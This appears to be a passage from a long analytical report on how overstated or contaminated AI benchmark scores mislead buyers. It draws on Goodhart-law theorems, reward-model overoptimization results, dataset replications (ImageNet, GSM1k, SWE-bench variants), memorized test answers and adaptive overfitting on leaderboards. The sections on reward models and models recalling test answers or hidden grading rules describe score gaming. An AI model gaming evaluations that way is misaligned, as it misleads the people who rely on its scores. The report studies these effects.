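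The top-scoring system is often both the better one and the one whose vendor overstated more. Finding out that the winner's vendor overstated more than its rival therefore doesn't show that the buyer chose the wrong system.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) gives the chance of picking the better of two options as an integral and solves it numerically. The arcsine formula gives the same answer directly. No such simple formula covers larger groups, but *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant* (David, O'Connell and Yang, 1977) works out where the top scorer on one measure is likely to rank on a second, correlated measure, and includes tables for the normal case.

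### Close competition makes overstating pay

So far, each vendor's overstatement has been due to chance. Now suppose two vendors overstate equally until one adds 2 points to its score, for instance by using a more generous harness. The difference between the two scores then has a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of √(2(σq² + σe²)).

| Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of noise | Standard deviation of score difference | Chance that the overstater wins |
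|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4.47 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 84% |

Without the extra points, the vendor would win half the time. The same 2 points therefore raise its chance of winning by 17 percentage points when quality varies widely and by 34 when the systems are nearly equal. Overstating helps a vendor most in mature markets, where the leading products are hard to tell apart. Some AI benchmarks show similarly close results. For example, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra put three companies' models within half a point of each other on DeepSWE.

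The extra overstatement harms the buyer about equally in both cases. It lowers the expected quality of the chosen system by about 0.15 points when quality varies by 3 points and by about 0.16 when it varies by 1. In the second case, where the race is closer, the buyer picks the wrong system more often but loses less each time. Most of the harm there falls on the honest rival, whose chance of a sale drops from 50% to 16%. Buyers in a close market therefore have only a weak reason to police small overstatements, even though vendors there have the strongest reason to make them.

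The incentive to overstate remains when there are more rivals. In the five-vendor example, each vendor starts with a 20% chance of winning, and a vendor that adds one point to its score raises its chance to about 27%. For a small addition, a vendor's chance rises per point by the expected maximum divided by nσ, where n is the number of vendors. Relative to its starting chance, the vendor's gain grows with the number of rivals.

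### When overstatement depends on quality

The assumption that overstatement is independent of quality could be wrong in either direction. A vendor with a weak system may need to flatter it more to make any sales. Stronger vendors, on the other hand, may have more staff and computing power to tune a harness for a test. Let r be the correlation between q and b. Then σ² gains an extra term, 2rσqσb, and for n vendors:

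**quality gained = expected maximum × (σq² + rσqσb) / σ**

Here are the results for five vendors and the same three standard deviations as before:

| Correlation r | Winner's lead | Quality | Overstatement | Noise | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (weaker vendors overstate more) | 3.29 | 2.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 4.35 | 2.80 | 1.24 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| +0.5 (stronger vendors overstate more) | 5.20 | 3.12 | 1.82 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

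The best system is harder to identify when vendors with weaker systems overstate more, because their scores move closer to those of stronger systems. If vendors with stronger systems overstate more, the gaps between scores widen, so the buyer is more likely to pick the best system but expects too much of it.

Disappointment and selection loss therefore move in opposite directions. In the first row, selection adds 0.82 points of disappointment (overstatement plus noise), and the buyer loses 1.02 points of quality. In the last row, selection adds 2.08 points of disappointment, but the buyer loses only 0.37 points of quality. A buyer who judged a market by how far its winners fell short would think the last row was the worst, though buyers get the best systems there. A later section covers comparisons of vendors' figures with independent ones, which give some idea of which row is closest to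 reality.

In an extreme case, the top scorer can be worse than a system picked at random. This happens when rσb is below −σq, which is possible only if overstatement varies more than quality. Suppose quality varies by 1 point, overstatement by 2 and noise by 1, and r is −0.75. The best-scoring of five systems is 0.34 points worse than average.

### When a few vendors overstate enormously

If overstatement follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, a vendor would almost never overstate by 20 points more than average. In practice, overstatements that large may be more common. Changing the harness moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, and a vendor that accidentally trained on a test's answers could also gain a lot.

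Suppose that 19 vendors in 20 do not overstate, while 1 in 20 publishes a score that is 20 points too high. Quality still varies by 3 points and noise by 1. The last column of the table shows the results for normally distributed overstatement with the same standard deviation, 4.4 points.

| Vendors | Chance of at least one large overstater | Quality gained, rare large overstatement | Quality gained, normal overstatement |
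|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.45 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 23% | 2.60 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.77 | 2.57 |
| 20 | 64% | 2.40 | 3.12 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.20 | 3.76 |

A vendor that overstates its score by 20 points almost always wins. If only one vendor does this, the buyer gets an average system. With few vendors, probably none of them does, and the buyer does better than under normal overstatement. As the number of vendors grows, the chance that at least one does grows faster than the benefit of a wider choice, so a buyer comparing 20 vendors does worse than one comparing 10. With well over 50 vendors, quality would rise again, because several would have the same 20 extra points and the buyer would tend to pick the best of those. That recovery depends on all large overstatements being the same size, because if they could be any size, one vendor would usually have overstated more than the rest.

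The general result concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than exponentially as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score that is the sum of true value and error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that as the required score rises without limit, the expected true value of whatever passes falls back to the plain average, as if nobody had selected at all. In the terms used here, with b + e as the error, the theorem has these conditions:

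- The error is independent of quality, and quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed. If two independent errors add up to a very large total, nearly all of it comes from one of them.
- Quality has a much lighter tail than the error. For some power p above 1, tᵖ × P(q > t) / P(error > t) must shrink to zero as t grows.

The theorem is about passing a threshold, but it also applies to picking the top score from a very large field. The winner has to beat the runner-up, whose score rises as more vendors join.

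Kwa and colleagues also prove that, when errors have light tails, a high enough threshold will raise expected quality as far as one likes. The theorem assumes that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) shrinks to zero as t grows, that the error is independent of quality, and that quality has a finite average but no upper limit. Normal errors meet the tail condition. Whether ever stricter selection helps therefore depends on the shape of the error's tail.

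A simpler model in *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows why. Each firm's performance is its skill plus luck, and half the firms have a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0. If luck is normal with a standard deviation of 1, 76% of the firms with performance above 1 are skilled, and 94% of those above 3. If luck follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has very heavy tails, the skilled share falls from 67% above 1 to 59% above 3 and 53% above 10.

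Denrell and colleagues prove that the share returns to 50% exactly when luck is "long-tailed", meaning that if luck exceeds some very large value, it almost certainly exceeds that value plus 1 as well. One point of skill then hardly affects who passes an extreme threshold. With a normal distribution, each further point of luck is much rarer than the last, so a point of skill helps a lot at high thresholds.

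### How far the theorems apply to AI scores

Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so no overstatement is strictly heavy-tailed. The theorems also apply in the limit, but a buyer compares only five or twenty systems. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can be large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The 20-point example shows that a bounded overstatement can make choosing among 20 systems worse than choosing among 10.

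*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines a case that resembles test scores more closely, because quality has a ceiling. Quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection gets stricter, expected quality first rises, then drops sharply to what it would be with no selection.

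They also give a rule of thumb for when selection becomes counterproductive. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, a selector should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. A correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping only about the best 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 the best 14%. By the same formula, choosing one system in five would require a correlation of about 0.98, well above the 0.80 in the five-vendor example. The rule assumes small errors with power-law tails, so it is a warning about such errors, not a limit on how many vendors a buyer should consider.

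Gao and colleagues had reward models choose the best of up to 60,000 answers, and used a larger reward model to stand in for the true judgment. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the true score of the chosen answer rose at first and then fell. The variance split cannot produce a fall, since it always gives a higher-scoring option higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors did not fit the split's assumptions or something else also contributed.

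Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails, the obvious possible cause, in the scores that a reward model gave to 16,000 computer-generated texts. The scores were close to normally distributed. The researchers think errors that depend on quality are a more likely cause, though they could not rule out rare extreme scores that their search missed.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how dependence can do this with light tails. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options within one standard deviation of the average get scores with normal errors of variance 4, while all others get accurate scores. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options, because only those have errors that can raise their scores so far. Expected quality is 0.74 among options that score above 1, but only 0.34 among those that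 score above 3. As the threshold keeps rising, expected quality slowly recovers toward 1, rather than returning to the average of 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre options need the least luck to pass. It never gets higher than 1, even though quality has no upper limit. An AI market would resemble this if the best vendors reported exact figures and middling vendors reported highly variable ones.

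Dependence can also make selection harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse options. Harder selection then makes expected quality fall without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a different example of dependent, heavy-tailed error, in which true value falls faster when the error's tail is less heavy. One might expect the reverse from the results for independent errors.

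A buyer can't detect these problems by checking how often scores rank pairs of systems correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that reward models with similar accuracy on pairs of answers could produce very different results under strong selection. Scores that identify the better of two systems 80% of the time may therefore be unreliable for picking the best of 20.

Selection identifies skill much better when errors are new each time than when they persist. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms, replacing the worst-performing 10% with new ones in each period. When each firm kept its initial luck, drawn from a Cauchy distribution, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back toward 50%. When every firm drew new luck from the same distribution in each period, the share kept rising. A vendor's overstatement is more like luck that a firm keeps, since a favorable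 test harness raises the vendor's score on every test.

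## What happened when ImageNet and other tests were rebuilt from scratch?

The harm from overstated scores depends on how much the overstatement varies between systems, which published scores don't show. One way to measure that variation is to rebuild a test with new items made by the same method, then run the same systems on both versions. The fall in a system's score is its replication drop. Equal drops point to a shift common to all the systems, while unequal drops suggest that some of the leaders ranked high because of the particular items in the old test.

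### How researchers rebuilt two image tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two image-recognition tests on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. In CIFAR-10, a model sorts tiny pictures into 10 classes, and in ImageNet it sorts photographs into 1,000. The team repeated the original recipes as closely as they could:

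1. They drew new images from the original sources. For CIFAR-10 this was a larger collection called Tiny Images. For ImageNet it was the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they only considered photographs from about the same years as the originals, because cars and phones have changed since.
2. They checked the labels in the original way. Two graduate students on the team did the job that paid students had done for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, online workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked those that showed the class in question. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*.
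3. For each ImageNet class, they sampled ten photographs with the same spread of selection frequencies as the original images, so that the new ones should be about as easy to recognize.

The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet test had 10,000. Recht and colleagues ran a decade's worth of models on them, mostly using code that the developers had published. Every model scored lower than it had on the original tests, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

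### Were the models overfitted, or were the new images harder?

The team split each model's drop into three parts:

**old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap**

- The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old score exceeds what the model would get on an unlimited supply of images like the old ones. It grows when developers tune their models to the test.
- The distribution gap is the difference between unlimited supplies of old-style and new-style images. It is positive if the new recipe produces harder images.
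- The sampling gap is luck in which new images the test happens to contain.

Luck cannot explain the ImageNet drops, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval for a score is at most 1 point either way. For a single model, there is no way to tell the other two gaps apart, but a large set of models offers a clue. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test. If tuning had inflated the scores, the later, higher-scoring models should have dropped the most. In fact they generally dropped the least, and straight lines fit the results well:

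**CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7**

**ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2**

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy. They could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by about the same amount, but that would only add to the drop that all the models shared.

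### What a buyer would have lost

Suppose a company had bought the top-scoring model, and its own images were like the new ones.

| Test | Model | Old score | New score | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
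| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 30 | 30 |

On ImageNet, the company would have bought PNASNet expecting a score of 82.9 and got 72.2, a disappointment of 10.7 points. PNASNet also lost first place, but the new leader, NASNet, scored 72.2 as well, so the selection loss was about zero. On CIFAR-10, the top model kept its place. The old scores were therefore a very good guide to which model to pick, even though they predicted its performance poorly.

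A slope above 1 means the old scores understated the differences in quality. PyramidNet led ResNet-110 by 4.9 points on the old CIFAR-10 test and by 10.3 on the new one. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. A classifier's score depends on how far its skill exceeds the average difficulty, measured on a bell-curve scale. If two classifiers score 95% and 90%, and harder images lower both by 0.4 on that scale, their scores fall to 89% and 81%, and the gap grows from 5 points to about 8. The gap is smaller on easy images because both classifiers get nearly all of them right.

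In this data, overstatement is larger for weaker models. The previous section found that this pattern makes the best system harder to identify, but here it did almost no harm because the relationship was so regular that the scores moved closer together without changing order. Having the scores closer together does make noise matter more. With a slope of 1.69, one point gained by luck on the old CIFAR-10 test could cancel out 1.69 points of real quality.

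### Why the new ImageNet was harder than intended

Recht and colleagues also built two easier versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. With only photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the ten most-picked photographs in each class, scores were 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Small choices about which correctly labeled images to include therefore affected scores more than any overfitting that may have built up over a decade.

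The main version should have matched the original, but models scored much lower on it, even though its photographs had an average selection frequency of 73%, against 71% for the old ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the discrepancy to noise in the selection frequencies.

With only about ten workers per photograph, a measured frequency is a rough estimate. Most Flickr candidates were probably worse than the images in ImageNet, which had already passed a quality check. A candidate that seven or eight workers in ten picked was therefore more likely than an original with the same result to be a mediocre photograph that scored well by chance. This is much like the winner's curse in choosing among vendors. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads.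 If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads all ten times and be matched to the rigged ones, even though they are still fair.

In a simplified version of their model, the new test is a mixture of the intended images and the unfiltered pool. If n workers see each image and quality in the pool follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the intended images make up n/(n + α + β) of the test. With ten workers and both parameters equal to 2, that share is 71%. Adding workers would bring it closer to 100%, but it would never reach 100%.

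To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognize after all. They then estimated how models would have scored if the new images had the same mix of true selection frequencies as the old. Reweighting by the new measurements cut the average drop in score from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard statistical correction for the remaining noise in those measurements brought it to 4.6, and a fuller model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

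About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from harder images. The other 3.6 may include overfitting, but they may also come from differences between workers or from changes over the years in what workers accept as, for example, a throne. The same correction lowered the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 in this analysis to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. That removes most of the evidence that ImageNet scores understated quality gaps, but there is still no sign that the leaders' gains weren't real.

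### Research models and products on sale

Vendors' scores may not keep their order as well as these did. The ImageNet models were research systems with public code, and one team ran them all. No vendor could gain from using its own test harness or leave out a bad result, and nobody was choosing which model to pay for. Their developers also mostly trained them on the same fixed set of images. Vendors of language models choose their own training data, much of it from the internet, where many tests and their answers are also posted. Test answers in the training data could therefore inflate some vendors' scores more than others', which could hardly happen on ImageNet.

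The first careful rebuilding of a language-model test did find such differences. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, rebuilt GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. To check the match, they asked people to spot the one new problem among five, and people succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k also did about equally well on both tests.

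The paper's latest version revised the largest drop to 8 points. Nearly all models in Microsoft's Phi family and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models showed little or no drop. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points, so a buyer going by the original scores could have chosen it over a model with no drop that was up to 6 points better. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also dropped sharply, as one would expect of models selected for their high scores.

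Buyers of the strongest models were safer, because those models' scores dropped little on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reason was more the models' ability than cleaner training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a noticeable drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had kept the test out of only that model's training data. A model that can solve nearly every problem gains little from having seen the answers. Buyers can therefore learn little from GSM1k about how much the same vendors gain from such exposure on tests that are hard for their models.

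Memorization was only part of the explanation. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger score drops, but the correlation was modest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or used GSM8k scores to choose which version of a model to release.

### Harder tests are not rebuilt tests

Newer replications mostly concern programming. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI dropped the 500-task benchmark it had helped make standard, citing flawed tests and leaked answers. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks. These models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so at least part of the score inflation was common to the main vendors.

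Several newer tests have produced much lower scores, but that alone doesn't show that the older scores were inflated. When Scale Labs released *SWE-Bench Pro*, the best models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks were designed to be longer, with solutions that change 107 lines of code on average, so a large drop was to be expected. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

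Harder tests can also lower systems' scores by very different amounts. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, replaced version 1.1 of its FrontierCode test with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), whose tasks have solutions that change 89% more lines of code. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped by 9.1 points, GPT-6 Astra by 10.5 and Gemini 4 Argon by 21.2. SWE-2 dropped by 26.1 points and went from third of six to last. These differences may have nothing to do with overstated scores, because a system can be good at small repairs and poor at large ones. A company that needs large repairs should use the newer scores.

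*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected recent software problems of the same type as SWE-bench's and tested one set-up on both with identical settings. The set-up solved 43.20% of the old tasks but at most 19.25% of the new ones. On the new test, it solved 22.96% of tasks from projects that had also appeared in SWE-bench and 18.89% of tasks from other projects. Familiarity with a project may explain that 4-point difference, but the rest of the 24-point drop could come from memorized fixes, harder problems or both. Results from one set-up also can't show whether drops vary by vendor. *SWE-rebench* (2025) compared several open models on old and fresh tasks. DeepSeek's models led on both, so a buyer choosing among those models would have kept the same vendor.

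Private code gives vendors even less chance to have trained on the answers. Scale Labs bought access to the code of 18 startups and made 276 tasks from it. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, while GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. GPT-5 led on the public tasks and Claude on the private ones, where Claude solved about 49 tasks and GPT-5 about 41. That difference is about as large as its standard error, roughly 3 percentage points, so the reversal is too weak to show that OpenAI's score was more inflated than Anthropic's.

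### Disguising the old tasks

A different approach keeps the tasks but removes clues that a model might remember. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified but left the faults to repair unchanged. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, shuffled the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. A function group called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite.

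Four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points when the code was disguised. Disguised code might just be harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues tried the same disguise on tasks that did not exist when the models came out. On those tasks the models had to search more, but their success rates held up. Because of that control, this is the best evidence among the coding studies that familiarity itself inflates scores, and by different amounts for different models. The four losses span 8.4 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4, though some of that variation is noise. In the previous section's five-vendor example, overstatement that varied by 4 points lowered the quality of the buyer's choice by 1.4 points.

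Drops among the top entries may be more even. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed tasks it judged contaminated from SWE-bench Verified and rescored the top ten entries. The seven that used Claude 4 models each lost 8 to 11% of their score, or 6 to 8 points for an entry that scored 75%. On a related benchmark, entries that used the same model in different harnesses also had similar relative drops. Leaked answers therefore seem to distort the choice between models more than the choice between harnesses for the same model.

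Models can become familiar even with a test designed to prevent leaks. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve never submitted the solutions to DeepSWE's tasks to the public projects. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran two models on 89 of those tasks and on versions from another benchmark, MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both drops are large, but they differ by only 2.5 points, well within the noise for 89 tasks, and Kimi stayed ahead. Without a control like Chen's, it is also unclear how much harder the modified tasks are.

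The same researchers found that a model's familiarity with a test can change from one version to the next. In 9 of 63 tasks on another coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden grading rules that nobody had given it, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A buyer who uses a vendor's past score drops to set a discount, as a later section does, should expect them to go out of date.

### A leader that may have memorized the test

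The largest difference between vendors comes from an experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that did not rebuild any tests. The researchers gave four base models (models that developers have not yet tuned into finished products) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced a misspelling in one of them. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model wrote out all of it, including the reference answer. They then recalculated the average score on 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

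| Base model | Developer | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE drops from first to last. If the adjusted scores measured true quality, a buyer who picked ERNIE would have a selection loss of 10 points, compared with almost none on ImageNet.

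But marking every leaked question wrong is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorized. ERNIE's score on GSM8k falls from 91.2% to 17.2% under this rule, because 80.1% of the questions leaked. The published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the leaked questions and 86% of the others. If the others were equally hard and new to the model, its score was inflated by only about 5 points rather than 74. But they may not have been new, because the experiment misses questions that a model remembers but doesn't write out. ERNIE's original lead over the runner-up was also about 5 points, so a buyer can't tell from these results whether it is the best or the worst of the four models.

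## Does using the same test many times inflate scores?

Reusing a test can inflate scores even if its answers never leak. Developers often run a test, change the system, run the test again and keep whatever raised the score. Some of those changes improve the system in general, but others help only with the particular items on that test. Score inflation from the latter is called adaptive overfitting.

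### How guesswork can look like skill

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much repeated testing can inflate the score of a player who knows nothing about the subject. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and its organizer keeps the answers secret but scores any list of answers a player submits.

1. The player submits many lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, give or take 2.2 points.
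2. The player throws away every list that scored 50% or less.
3. For each question, the player takes a majority vote among the remaining lists and submits the result.

Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance on this test, and the vote adds up those small advantages. The player would still score 50% on new questions. The table compares the vote with submitting the luckiest list.

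| Random lists scored | Luckiest list, 500 questions | Majority vote, 500 questions | Luckiest list, 2,000 questions | Majority vote, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 56% | 60% | 53% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 79% | 54% | 66% |

Picking the luckiest list is non-adaptive reuse, because the player could have written all the lists before seeing any score. The majority vote is adaptive, because earlier scores determine what the player submits next. For k lists and n questions, the two kinds of inflation grow as follows:

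**luckiest list: at most about 50 × √(2 ln k / n) points**

**majority vote: about 23 × √(k / n) points, while k is well below n**

The second formula multiplies the average advantage over chance of a list that survives step 2, about 40/√n points, by the gain from a vote among m such lists, about 0.8√m. Roughly half the lists survive, so m is about k/2.

The difference matters most when there are many tries. If the number of lists grows from 100 to 1,000, an organizer would need about 1.7 times as many questions to keep the luckiest list's inflation steady, but ten times as many to keep the vote's inflation steady.

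### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much each score reveals. Scores are error rates, so lower is better. The organizer chooses a step size in advance, such as 1 point.

1. A developer submits a system, and the organizer computes its error rate on the hidden answers.
2. If this beats the best published error rate by more than the step, the organizer publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. It becomes the new best.
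3. Otherwise, the organizer repeats the old best and says nothing about how the new system did.

This procedure would give the random lists almost no useful feedback, because their scores differ by only a point or two. The proof relies on the published figure changing rarely. With a step of 1 point, it can improve only about 100 times, however many systems developers submit. The possible histories of feedback are therefore few enough for the ordinary, non-adaptive error bounds to cover all of them at once.

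The guarantee concerns the gap between the published best error rate and the lowest true error rate among all systems submitted so far. With a well-chosen step, the largest such gap is very likely to be no more than a constant times:

**(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)**

The bound now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, but it shrinks slowly as the test grows. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound takes eight times as many test items, while the best bound any method could achieve would take four times as many.

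Because a good step size is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically. This version publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two systems. When they attacked it with random lists on a simulated test with 4,000 hidden answers, its scores were only slightly biased, while scores reported the ordinary way were badly inflated.

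They then replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder's rankings nearly matched the real ones, and the few changes in the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. Because little overfitting had occurred in that contest, the replay shows that the Ladder doesn't distort accurate rankings, but not whether it corrects rankings that overfitting has distorted.

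The Ladder also has weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports one that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) describes another attack that misleads the Ladder, and proves that no method can beat the ⅓ exponent if its published scores always stay close to the actual test results. Hardt's solution adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score. This raises the exponent to 0.4, so halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many items instead of eight.

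### What 120 competitions showed

These results describe what a determined player could do. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined what usually happens, using 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle splits the items of each test into a public and a private part. Entrants see only their public scores until the contest ends, when the private scores decide the winner. If entrants had overfitted to the public items, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

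Comparing scores on two random parts of a test is cleaner than rebuilding the test, as researchers did with ImageNet, because the two parts are equally hard on average. Roelofs and colleagues made this comparison for all contest submissions and for the top 10%, and checked whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. They found little sign of overfitting in most contests. The evidence was less clear among the top submissions, but any effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy.

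Most of the exceptions had an obvious cause. In a contest about decoding brain recordings, the organizers split the data by person instead of at random, so the public and private parts really were different. Other exceptions had very small tests, such as one with 209 public and 209 private items.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), by contrast, warns that entrants can easily overfit to a public leaderboard. However, part of its evidence is a selection of the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores. These competitions show that large gaps occur, but not that they are common.

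In 2014, nearly 2,000 people took part in a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in simulated particle collisions. According to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, the team that led the public ranking had used a semi-automatic procedure to adjust its settings to the public score, and it finished eighth. The winner credited careful nested cross-validation, which means tuning on some parts of the training data and checking the result on others. A buyer who trusted the public ranking would have picked the wrong system, though the top ten were close together and the loss may have been small.

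### Why the effect may be so mild

One proposed reason is that developers mostly try similar systems. Suppose 100 versions of a model give identical answers to 450 of 500 yes-or-no questions and guess on the other 50. The best version's score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, compared with 5.6 if all 100 had guessed on every question. Blum and Hardt saw that the best submissions in the photo contest tended to fail on the same pictures.

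Many tests have more than two possible answers per question, so repeated guessing reveals the right answers much more slowly. On a yes-or-no question, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 possible answers it reveals almost nothing. However, a developer can still test many versions of a system and pick the luckiest.

Developers' habits may also limit the inflation. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test only to check whether a new system clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rules.

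### Automated tuning overfits more

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, tested two programs that choose a learning method and its settings on 64 datasets. One used random search, which ignores earlier results, and the other used Bayesian optimization, which uses them to decide what to try next. Each run made 250 tries and picked the one that scored best on a validation set, typically 500 examples held back for comparing settings. The researchers then measured the winner's true quality on separate data.

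The winners from Bayesian optimization scored 3.3 points too high on average when the task had two classes and 2.9 points too high when it had more. The median inflation was 2.3 points in both cases. Testing each setting on ten different splits of the data reduced the average inflation to 1.8 points on the four datasets tested this way.

Some of this is the winner's curse from picking the best of 250 tries. To isolate the adaptive part, Schröder and colleagues looked at every setting the program proposed, not just the one it picked. On one dataset, the settings that Bayesian optimization proposed early in a run had accurate scores on average, while those near the end scored about 0.8 points too high. The score of the setting it picked was 2.2 points too high. Scores drifted upward in 41 of the 48 classification datasets, but in only 3 of the 16 datasets where the task was to predict a number.

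A bigger validation set only partly corrects the inflation. On the same dataset, the winner from Bayesian optimization was 1.1 times as inflated as the winner from random search when the validation set had 100 examples, and 3.3 times as inflated when it had 5,000. Adding examples reduces the inflation from chance faster than the inflation from learning from earlier scores. Bayesian optimization still found better settings than random search did.

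Inflated scores do not necessarily lead to worse choices. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured the loss of true quality directly. They define overtuning as how much worse the final choice is than the best of the settings that led at some earlier point in the run, expressed as a share of the run's largest true improvement. If tuning raises a system's true score from 70 to 74 and the program then switches to a setting worth 73, it has lost a quarter of the gain.

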